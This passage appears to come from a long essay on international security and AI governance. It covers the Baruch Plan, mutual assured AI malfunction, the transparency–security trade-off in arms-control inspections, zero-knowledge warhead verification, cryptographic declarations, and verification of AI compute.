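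Few scholars have followed Wendt, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes as something of an outlier. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt neglects human choice and the conditions that might make a world state possible. His theory is also very hard to refute, because it allows any number of setbacks as long as the world eventually recovers from them. And the ever more destructive weapons that drive the process could kill everyone before a world state formed.

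### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States proposed something like a singleton for atomic energy alone. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to a United Nations commission. It drew on a report by advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had concluded that inspection alone would not work. If nations ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each plant was secretly serving a weapons programme. The advisers instead wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous activity. Any national uranium plant would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would only have to find it.

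Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. It also insisted on keeping its veto, and it distrusted an authority in which the Americans and their friends would have a majority. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

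International ownership would have made inspection much simpler, but the two countries still had to decide which of them would give something up first. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and gone without a bomb while the United States still had several. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to build more. Gray's explanation also fits, since Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme and might have rejected any terms.

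### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Mutual threats could keep order without a world authority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the leading AI powers already deter each other this way. If one state tried to dominate the world with a vastly superior AI, it would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the system, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. Knowing this, no state would try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

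The sabotage could begin with spying and continue with hidden tampering, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, a rival could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical because burying a data centre can make construction take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. In the border province example, B would wreck A's missile project instead of invading. If sabotage were easy and reliable, the shift in power that makes B want to attack would never happen.

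Verification has a place in this scheme, but it depends on the threat of sabotage, because the three expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by force. A state that might sabotage its rival's data centres can demand to inspect them, and the rival has a reason to agree, because inspectors could confirm that a data centre was only running consumer services. AI verifiers might be able to confirm this without revealing secrets.

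Critics mostly doubt that states would carry out the threat. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They are also unsure that cyberattacks would be enough. They allow that a government might take the risk if its rival's AI was visibly improving itself rapidly, but by then the government might have very little time to act.

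Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, whereas this kind of deterrence requires a government to strike first, based on its own judgement of what a piece of software is about to become. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to see what was happening and sabotage it.

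Even if the threats worked, they might not work for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect any such arrangement to be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the stand-off should not last for decades, and see it as a way to buy time and give states a reason to accept verification. The stand-off is therefore not really an alternative to a permanent treaty, and it might be how rivals reach one.

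### Is a permanent treaty already a singleton?

Suppose A and B sign MacAskill's treaty. All their military AI systems obey it, neither state can withdraw, and an AI institution decides whether new weapons fall under the ban. This may no longer be an agreement between rivals.

One answer is that a permanently binding arrangement between rival states is effectively a singleton. Bostrom says that a moral code could count as one if it spread everywhere, enforced itself and coordinated the behaviour of the whole world. Wendt distinguishes collective security from a world state by whether members can leave. His world state could keep separate national armies and would not need a single government, as long as it could make binding decisions about the use of force. On this view, the rival states are no longer sovereign in the one area that made them rivals.

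The other answer is that the states have only limited their own choices. Each keeps its own laws, taxes, leaders and foreign policy, and the institution has no goals beyond those in the agreement. It lacks the second of Bostrom's two powers, since it cannot tax anyone or redraw a border. An unbreakable agreement does not create a ruler over the states, just as a contract between two companies does not merge them.

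The second answer works well for a treaty whose meaning is always clear. It is weaker for one that must last for centuries, because some institution will have to decide whether the treaty covers weapons its drafters never imagined. If neither state can overrule that institution or leave the treaty, the institution has the final say on questions of war, which makes it a singleton at least for security, though a much more limited one than a world government. If the states can leave, they are still independent rivals, and the peace lasts only as long as both want it. Drexler's strong defences may be the one way to avoid this choice, since B would have less to fear from A's departure if A still could not mount a successful attack.

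### Where the positions part

Those who expect AI to make treaties permanent, those who expect politics to defeat them and those who rely on dominance or threats disagree about nine questions:

1. Can inspectors see enough to catch a serious breach without learning how to attack the state they inspect?
2. Can cryptography prove that a state is complying while its secrets stay hidden?
3. Will AI do more for states that search for weapons or for states that hide them?
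4. Can a state verify what its rival intends, or only what its rival owns?
5. Can machines hold later governments to a promise that those governments would gain by breaking?
6. Does the history of arms control give any reason to expect a treaty to last for centuries?
7. Who would control the inspectors and their AI systems, and could one side capture them?
8. Could one state get so far ahead that neither treaties nor threats would restrain it?
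9. If a small risk of failure remained each year, how likely would catastrophe become over centuries?

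## Whether inspectors can see enough without seeing too much

Arms races raise the same puzzle that Fearon found in wars, since both sides could often avoid the expense by striking a bargain. Fear of cheating only partly explains why they don't, because a state that is keeping an agreement can prove it by letting its rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse because of what else the rival would see. Inspectors who search a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off: a state may be unable to prove that it is complying without revealing enough to give its rival a military advantage.

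### How much the inspecting side needs to see

Unlike in the border province example, B is now the state that might build the missile, and A wants to check. In each period the two states divide a set of disputed goods worth 1. A either offers B a share or takes costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open its territory to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to costly conflict.

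If B accepts, it can still invest secretly in arms. If the investment succeeds, it becomes public immediately and B can demand a larger share. If it fails, A has some chance of detecting the attempt before the next period. That chance is lower when B is closed and A has to rely on spies and satellites.

Without a deal, B arms and stays closed, and A either puts up with this or fights. Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix that B stays closed because opening up would weaken it in a conflict. B isn't trying to hide that it is arming, which A can work out anyway.

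In a deal, A gives B better terms for as long as it does not catch B arming. The deal can deter secret arming only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλG*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | What 1 next period is worth today | 0.95 |
| *λ* | Chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds | 0.1 |
| *k* | Cost of that investment | 0.1 |
| *S* | What the two states together gain from the deal, compared with what follows if it breaks down | 2 |
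| *G* | What B would have once armed, minus what it would have if A caught it | 6 |
| *τ* | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To be found |

The right side of the condition is B's temptation to arm, the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left side is what B stands to lose by arming. *S* is the most A can offer B for complying, and B forfeits it if the arming succeeds, or if it fails and A notices.

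With the example's figures, the temptation is 0.47 and the left side is 1.9 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*). A therefore needs a detection chance of at least 0.16 per period. Even at that rate, a state that kept trying for ten periods without success would have about an 83 per cent chance of being caught. If the gain from arming doubles to 12, the required chance rises to 0.50. If the gain stays at 6 but B becomes twice as likely to succeed in any one period, it rises to 0.43.

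Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is lower for a treaty that leaves a state a hundred nuclear weapons than for one that leaves it none, because a few hidden bombs would matter much less on top of a hundred. If A can reach the minimum with its own spies and satellites, the two states can agree without inspections. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in, and then it has to worry about how A might use what they learn.

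### How much the inspected side can safely show

With a discount factor of 0.95, a stream of 1 per period is worth 20 in total. Suppose conflict would be worth 14 to A and 4 to B, and arming would raise B's value to 10. These invented figures give the surplus of 2 and the gain of 6 used above.

B can always expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth about 4.5 to it. A deal can therefore leave A with at most 15.5. If the inspectors learned so much that conflict became worth more than 15.5 to A, A would do better to attack or to outbuild B than to keep the agreement. Formally, a deal with inspections must also satisfy

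1 + *δW*<sub>o</sub> − *k* + *δ*[*λW*<sub>n</sub> + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

Here *W*<sub>o</sub> is the value of conflict to A while B is open, *W*<sub>n</sub> is the value of conflict to B once B is armed (10), and *V* is what B gets without a deal if it is closed (4). The 1 stands for the current period, whose goods the two sides divide before B can cheat. The right side is the total of 20.

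Coe and Vaynman call this the security requirement. It sets a maximum on openness, and the transparency requirement sets a minimum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. To see how the minimum can exceed the maximum, suppose that A can detect nothing from outside, and that inspections shift the value of conflict from B to A in proportion to how much they detect.

| Shift in the value of conflict for each 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
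|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.2 | 18% | 75% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 23% | 30% | Barely |
| 0.8 | 29% | 19% | No |

The minimum rises too, because the more A could win by fighting, the less it will concede to keep B compliant. In the last row, any inspection good enough to deter B would tempt A to attack. Both states would prefer a treaty to conflict, but A cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. The trade-off is therefore a commitment problem for the inspecting state.

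The trade-off between verification and secrecy depends on which sites inspectors have to visit and what else is there. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are few and large, and they work slowly. A state can quickly turn the material into a bomb at almost any military base, so a treaty that banned only that last step would need inspectors at military bases, which are far more sensitive. Opening a factory to inspectors also reveals less about a state whose press already reports on its economy and armed forces than about a secretive state.

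The online appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and inspect each other. The results are similar, except that the trade-off has to be mild enough for both.

### Without the trade-off, a deal always exists

Coe and Vaynman prove (Corollary 2) that if inspectors learn nothing useful except whether B is arming, a deal is always possible, however much B would gain by cheating. Detection need not be perfect. If A is almost certain to notice, a B that cheats ends up much as it would have without a treaty, because A knows that B is arming and responds as it would have anyway. Signing has not weakened A, and both states saved the cost of the arms race while the treaty lasted.

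This model is the best theoretical support for the optimists. If AI systems could separate evidence of compliance from every other secret, rivals would not need to trust each other or settle their quarrels first. The model also answers part of Gray's paradox, because a hostile B differs only in having more to gain from arming, and enough detection can deter it.

But the proof assumes that each period is too short for B to make much progress before A reacts. Suppose that the gain from arming is 12 and B has an even chance of succeeding within one period. Its temptation is then 5.6, but it can lose at most 1.9, even if A is certain to notice. With that gain, perfect detection deters B only if its chance of success is below about 17.5 per cent per period. A can respond slowly or weakly, but it must find out and begin to respond before B has a good chance of finishing. Faster weapons development,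 which many people expect from AI, would make that harder.

The model also treats each state as a single rational agent that knows every figure involved. In practice, A would have to estimate how much B wants the missile, and B would have to estimate how much an inspection would help A in a war. Vaynman's later work on agreements between enemies partly relaxes the assumption of full knowledge by making each side unsure how strongly the other wants to cheat.

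In the model, A also never receives a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman think a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain because a state might be punished despite complying. Over a peace meant to last a thousand years, even one serious false alarm per century would create about ten chances for a breakdown.

### Battleships and aircraft between the wars

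The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships but did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long. Spies could miss a small breach of the tonnage limits, but governments thought small breaches hardly mattered.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Spies were not enough to check compliance, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, but inspectors could have checked it. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, the most suspicious of the Allies, admitted that the supervision had worked.

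Britain did not want inspectors in its depots. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

Part of the British worry was that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. This fits the model only loosely, since the model is about an inspecting state that exploits what it learns by attacking or arming. But the worry was still a reason for secrecy, which suggests that states may have more such reasons than the model includes.

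Coe and Vaynman searched British and American records and found little sign that governments limited battleships because they saw them as offensive weapons, the alternative explanation that Jervis's theory might suggest. Governments argued about which weapons were offensive, but each tended to describe the ones it relied on most as defensive.

The powers could have avoided inspections by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, because violations would then have been easy to see, but nobody was likely to accept such a ban. A treaty on AI could face a similar choice if a limit on all large data centres were the only one outsiders could check.

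### Counting launchers from space

American and Soviet officials saw the problem early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA study warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union fewer places to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. A 1959 Soviet proposal to the United Nations described the same tradeoff.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their current numbers, with inspectors checking compliance. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspectors. It also had fewer weapons, so a freeze would have left it behind. American officials privately doubted the proposal because inspectors might learn about American warheads and the devices that helped those warheads get through defences.

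The 1972 agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) relied on satellites instead of inspectors. Satellites could reliably detect silos and submarines, but not the missiles themselves, so the agreement limited launchers.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give another explanation. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and long-range missiles, so finding a site did not show what it was for. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets had become larger and were launched from their own well-known centres.

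Both explanations are consistent with the model, and both may be right, but they have different implications for AI. If better satellites made agreement possible in 1972, better AI monitoring might do the same for future treaties. But if the weapons had instead become easier to tell apart, better monitoring may do little for a treaty on military and civilian systems that really are the same.

### The missile factory gate

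Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor because their mobile launchers could move at night. In the first negotiations over them, between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it believed the inspectors would study the weaknesses of its weapons.

The Americans eventually concluded they could not accept their own proposal either. Officials mocked it as the "Fruit Loops" plan because it might have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. They were more worried about exposing stealth technology and radar, and the CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

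One of the hardest problems was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had an identical first stage and looked alike from outside. If inspectors had opened every canister, they would have learned a lot about the permitted missile. American engineers instead designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate, which measured the second stage well enough to tell the two apart and revealed little else. The Soviet side later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

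Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what they had to lose. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the weak and disorganised Soviet divisions there. The politicians outvoted him. They had come to think that the armed forces were hiding incompetence more than military secrets, and inspections might help Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, control the military. This is hard to fit into a model that treats each state as a single agent, because the Soviet military was partly trying to protect its position at home.

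The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 provided for short-notice inspections of agreed sites and continuous monitoring at the gate of one factory on each side. In terms of the model, the scanner reduced how much each bit of detection revealed, like moving from the bottom row of the table towards the top. It did not need to detect more than an inspector with a torch would.

### How far the cases go

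The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases, including the one between Iraq and the United States, account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries. That figure covers all spending in those arms races, whatever drove it, so it indicates that the trade-off arose in some of the most expensive rivalries in history, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

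The case studies are good evidence that officials worried about the trade-off, because documents written during the negotiations record those worries. They are weaker evidence that the trade-off decided the outcome. Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of missile talks, and Vaynman thinks doubts about each side's intentions also helped to produce the treaty. It is also easy to judge a trade-off severe after a negotiation has failed. And because Coe and Vaynman chose which cases to study, the cases cannot show how often the trade-off prevents agreement.

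In a broader test, Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use each one. Inspecting a widely used technology reveals more about the military and economic activity around it.

Five cases combine both difficulties: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. The only agreement covering any of them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The superpowers failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. Civilian and military nuclear plants also look alike, but states have accepted inspectors there because a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or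 aircraft.

This is better evidence than a few selected negotiations, though the scores still depend on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. Their list leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it does not cover the chips that inspectors would probably count under an AI treaty.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) thinks such a treaty would fall between the easy and the hard cases. A large data centre is a visible industrial site that uses a lot of power. But the same machines may serve companies, spies and the armed forces, so an inspector who checked their workload could also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

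Daley also doubts that technology can settle how much detection is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than findings from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman would reply that, without the trade-off, the two sides could have adopted whatever level of inspection satisfied the most suspicious people in each country.

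### When better monitoring is also better spying

New technology can make it easier or harder for inspectors to see enough, and easier or harder to keep them from seeing too much. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, suggests asking three questions about any new tool, whether it is AI, drones, small satellites or digital manufacturing. How much more does it let a state see without the other's help? Can the inspecting side show that it controls the information it collects? Does the tool also make weapons easier to hide?

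The optimists' case is strongest on the first question. If AI analysis of satellite images and trade records gave A the 16 per cent detection chance it needs in the example, the two states could agree without letting inspectors in.

Where A still needs inspectors, better analysis could help it both detect violations and learn other military secrets. Suppose AI doubled what A could detect on each visit, and also doubled the military value of everything else the inspectors saw. A would need half as many visits, but each would reveal twice as much, so every row of the table would stay the same. AI improves the prospects for a treaty only if it helps A find violations more than it helps A work out other secrets.

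Daley gives some reasons to think a better monitor could make agreement harder. An AI system could combine harmless-looking reports on chip use with satellite images, electricity consumption and hiring records to infer what a laboratory was building. B would also have to consider what A's future systems might learn from data that A had stored. If B responded by supplying less, A would become less certain that B was complying and would ask for more access.

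Coe and Vaynman think a neutral monitor, such as an AI verifier that reported only on compliance, could avoid the trade-off in principle. Both states would have to trust it to report any breach and keep everything else secret, but the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq. Cryptography might reduce the need for such trust.

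## Proving compliance without revealing secrets: cryptographic inspection

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Computer scientists invented such proofs in the 1980s for mathematical statements. If rival states could apply them to weapons inspections, inspectors would learn whether a state was keeping a treaty but nothing that would help an attacker. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is then always possible, as long as the inspecting state can detect cheating and respond fast enough.

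### Marbles and buckets

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two small bags that hold the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, picking a large random number for each pair and pouring that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts those too. If the bags hold 37 marbles each and the buckets already held 5,214, he finds 5,251 in both. Bob can then be almost certain that the bags match, but he has learned almost nothing about how many marbles each one held.

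Suppose one bag holds three more marbles than the other. Alice could hide this with a pair of buckets that differ by three the other way, but only if Bob leaves that pair until last. Her chance of succeeding is one in ten, and if they play three times it falls to one in a thousand.

### How a warhead can produce a blank image

A state that promises to dismantle 100 warheads could hand over 100 convincing fakes and keep the real ones. Inspectors could expose fakes by measuring them, but the same measurements on a real warhead would reveal how it works. This is one reason past treaties counted missiles and bombers instead.

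Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way around the problem in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Inspectors from A compare each of B's warheads with a reference warhead they already believe is genuine. They shine a beam of neutrons through each one, and detectors on the far side count the neutrons that get through. A suitable detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles remain, so B can give the detector a starting count of bubbles before the inspection.

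With invented numbers, the procedure works like this:

1. A and B agree on the count that a detector should show if nothing blocks the beam, say 1,000 bubbles.
2. B privately measures a genuine warhead. Behind a dense part the detector counts 300, and behind a thin part it counts 800.
3. B preloads the two detectors with the differences, 700 and 200. The full set of preloads is the complement of the warhead's image, like a photographic negative.
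4. A chooses the angle and the energy of the beam. B brings a preloaded set of detectors for each warhead, including the reference, and A decides at random which set goes behind which warhead.
5. Behind a genuine warhead, both detectors now reach 1,000. A fake that lets 450 neutrons through the dense part produces 1,150 there, and the difference shows.

A learns nothing from a flat reading of 1,000 because A knew in advance what it would look like. The random variation must also match what A expects. Neutron counts fluctuate more when their average is higher. If B's preloads were exact, only the neutrons that came through the warhead would add variation, and after many inspections A could work out their number. B therefore preloads the detectors with a neutron source too, so the total fluctuates just as it would with no warhead.

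A's random choice serves the same purpose as Bob's. B could prepare a negative that matched a fake, but A might put those detectors behind the reference warhead, which would then produce an uneven image. With one reference and one fake, B has an even chance of escaping detection in each round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. The method also protects B's secrets only if B is honest, because an uneven image reveals something about the objects behind it. This gives B another reason not to cheat.

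### What the experiments tested

The 2014 results came from calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a small physical version, with aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead and seven bubble detectors in a row. The correct arrangement gave a flat reading, and chance alone would produce at least as much variation 47 per cent of the time. Three fakes, which had the pattern reversed, a steel cube added or a steel cube removed, gave readings that a genuine object would produce less than once in a trillion tries. The fourth, which had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, gave a reading as uneven as a genuine object would produce 1.3 per cent of the time. A treaty that required 99 per cent confidence to reject an object would have let this fake through unless the inspectors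 tested it again.

Philippe and Goldston's team also calculated the maximum chance that a cheat would escape detection. If B presents *n* objects, including the reference, and a single test misses a fake with probability *β*, B escapes detection with probability at most 1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*). For ten objects and a 10 per cent miss rate, this limit is 19 per cent. Three independent rounds would bring it below 1 per cent.

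Fast neutrons do not distinguish well between heavy materials, so a fake with the right shape and density might pass. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp et al., 2016) proposed a method that identifies isotopes, the different forms of an element such as uranium. Each isotope absorbs high-energy photons at its own set of energies. The photon beam passes through the warhead and then hits a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts the inspector does not know, and the detectors measure only what the foil gives off. The inspector can tell whether two warheads produce the same signal, but cannot work out what is inside them without knowing the foil's exact composition.

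Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tested this using plates of depleted uranium to represent the warhead and replacing uranium with lead to make the fakes. They measured how many standard deviations each object differed from the reference, and suggested raising an alarm at three or five. Fakes with all their uranium replaced scored between 7.9 and 10.7, and one with half replaced scored 4.6. The genuine object scored 1.7 when they measured it again.

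One repeat measurement of a genuine object is not enough to estimate how often the method would accuse an honest state. If false alarms came only from chance, a threshold of three standard deviations would wrongly flag about one genuine warhead in 370, or nearly three in a treaty covering 1,000. Vavrek and colleagues attribute most of the 1.7 to day-to-day changes in the beam, so the real rate could be higher. A threshold of five would almost eliminate false alarms due to chance, but the half-lead fake would have passed.

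The method also reveals more than a flat image does. By comparing several peaks in the signal, A might be able to estimate how much uranium the warhead contains. B could add plates of a thickness unknown to A, so that A could calculate only an upper limit. Real warheads are also much thicker than the plates tested, but Vavrek's team estimated that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could measure one in 15 minutes to 5 hours, depending on the design.

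Later work has used slower neutrons, which need smaller equipment. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, showed experimentally that the comparison worked with a simple encrypting filter. Zalavadia and colleagues (2026), in *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System*, identified uranium and plutonium with a portable system in two hours. They measured the composition to within 5 per cent of the known value for uranium and 6 per cent for plutonium. These results are promising for verification, but they also show how much an inspector could learn from unmasked data.

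### Who supplies the detector and the reference warhead

B will worry that a detector supplied by A secretly stores the warhead's design, and A will worry that a detector supplied by B always reports a match. Neither can rule this out by examining the detector's chips if they are modern, because a modern chip has millions of parts too small to check with X-rays. Bubble detectors avoid the problem because they contain no electronics. Other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s.

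*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026) describes a circuit that replaces the computer with about 500 ordinary electrical parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. The circuit counts neutrons only during time windows that the two states have agreed on, and discards the rest of the signal. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal. With an encrypting foil in place, the circuit distinguished enriched from depleted uranium by six standard deviations. The team has not yet tested it on plutonium, or on fakes that contain the right materials in the wrong shape. The states would also have to check the detector, power supply and cables.

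To guard against tampering, A could supply ten copies of the equipment and let B take eight apart. If A had tampered with two copies, B would have only about a 2 per cent chance of missing both. But B would miss a single tampered copy one time in five, so this works well only if one tampered copy is not enough to steal anything.

The reference warhead is a harder problem, because these methods show only that two objects match. If the reference is a fake, every matching fake will pass. The usual proposal is for A to make an unannounced visit to a missile base and pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty. B has little reason to put fakes there, since it relies on those missiles to deter an attack. This reasoning doesn't apply to a type of warhead that B has already retired, which may well be the type it offers to dismantle. Vavrek's team left the problem open because a complete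 answer requires classified knowledge of how a country moves and stores its warheads.

Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's warheads under an arms control agreement. The physics looks promising, but nobody has tested it against a government that is trying to cheat.

### Sealed declarations

Before inspections begin, A will want a list of B's weapons sites, which A could also use as a list of targets. Cryptography lets B commit to the whole list and reveal it gradually. B adds a long random number to the list, runs both through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string, and publishes the string. When B later reveals the list and the random number, A repeats the calculation. If B has changed even one character, the strings will not match. The random number stops A from discovering the list early by hashing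 likely guesses.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a declaration system for North Korea, which might have 100 to 200 sites to declare. They divided the map into 151,200 points, each about a mile from the next. Each point gets a sealed entry that either describes a site or records that nothing is there. The system hashes pairs of entries together, then pairs of the results, until a single string covers the whole country. North Korea could then open entries one at a time without revealing the others, starting with sites the United States already knows about and opening more as talks progress.

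If the United States suspected a site that North Korea had not yet revealed, it could give the coordinates and ask for proof that the site was in the declaration. If it was, inspectors could wait until North Korea revealed it; if not, they would have to visit. Each answer would also confirm or rule out a target, so North Korea would have to limit the number of questions. A sealed declaration stops a state from changing its story later, but it doesn't reveal omitted sites, because the other side has to suspect a site before it can ask about it.

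*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea from sites to individual warheads. Each warhead has a "passport" that records every move, repair and change of parts. For each event, the owner sends its rival a sealed entry and a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows the treaty's rules, such as a limit on how long a train journey may take. From time to time, the rival can ask to see selected details. In tests, making a proof took about 33 minutes on a rented cloud computer, and checking one took less than 25 milliseconds. At 10,000 entries a day, a country would need roughly 260 such computers, which is very little computing power for a nuclear state.

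The proof covers only what the owner has written down. If B enters a false location, it can still prove that the record obeys every rule. Perry and Zhukov rely on the inventory systems that the United States and Russia already keep for their own use, and argue that a false second set of records would be risky because it could lead to lost warheads or be exposed by a rival's spies. Their argument is a reason to expect fairly honest records, but physical inspections would still have to confirm them.

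### Proving what a computer has done

An AI treaty might require B to show that it tested a new model for dangerous abilities or stayed below a limit on training. B could not simply give A the model, because A could copy it. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the two states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre where neither can read the other's data.

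B would do its ordinary work in its own data centres, where equipment that A had inspected would produce sealed records of the code, data and models B used. B would later send encrypted copies to the neutral centre, which would check them against the records. The centre would then run A's tests, some of them secret so that B could not prepare for them, and would report only the results.

The sealed records could come from the AI chips themselves. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's owner and can prove which program the chip ran. Network equipment could instead seal a record of everything that passes between groups of chips. This equipment can be simpler and older than the AI chips, so the two states could inspect it or make it together.

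Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Network devices might take only months to develop and install, while new features built into AI chips would need several years to spread. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years. MacAskill's treaty would require verification of such weapons, because it covers every military AI system and robot in both countries.

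Nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Nvidia did not design confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. An attacker who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second may be able to extract data from it. Harack's team also point out that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be secure against a determined attack by a capable state. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect states to be able to get around these hardware methods until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

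Even a perfectly secure centre could leak secrets through its answers. A could design a series of tests whose combined results revealed how B's model worked. B would want to examine the tests first, but A needs to keep some of them secret.

### How long the cryptography would last

Much of today's encryption depends on problems that are hard for computers, though nobody has proved they must stay hard. RSA, a widely used system, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a much larger one. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. People using AI coding agents then broke the record twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its Devin agent, and Stephen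 Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with its model Claude.

According to the same article, the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Weis said 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of such chips. By the usual formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. Longer keys are therefore still safe from this approach, but they would not be safe from a much better method or a large quantum computer.

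If B might soon be able to forge proofs, the two states can switch to a new system, and the proofs A checked while forgery was impossible remain good evidence. But switching doesn't protect secrets B has already sent, because A can store the encrypted files and read them once the encryption is broken. Over centuries, B should assume that A will eventually read anything it sends in encrypted form.

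The bubble detectors are the safest in this respect. A flat image contains no information about the warhead, so no future computer can extract any. The foil method does not depend on a hard mathematical problem either, but if someone leaked the composition of the foil thirty years later, A could decode its old measurements.

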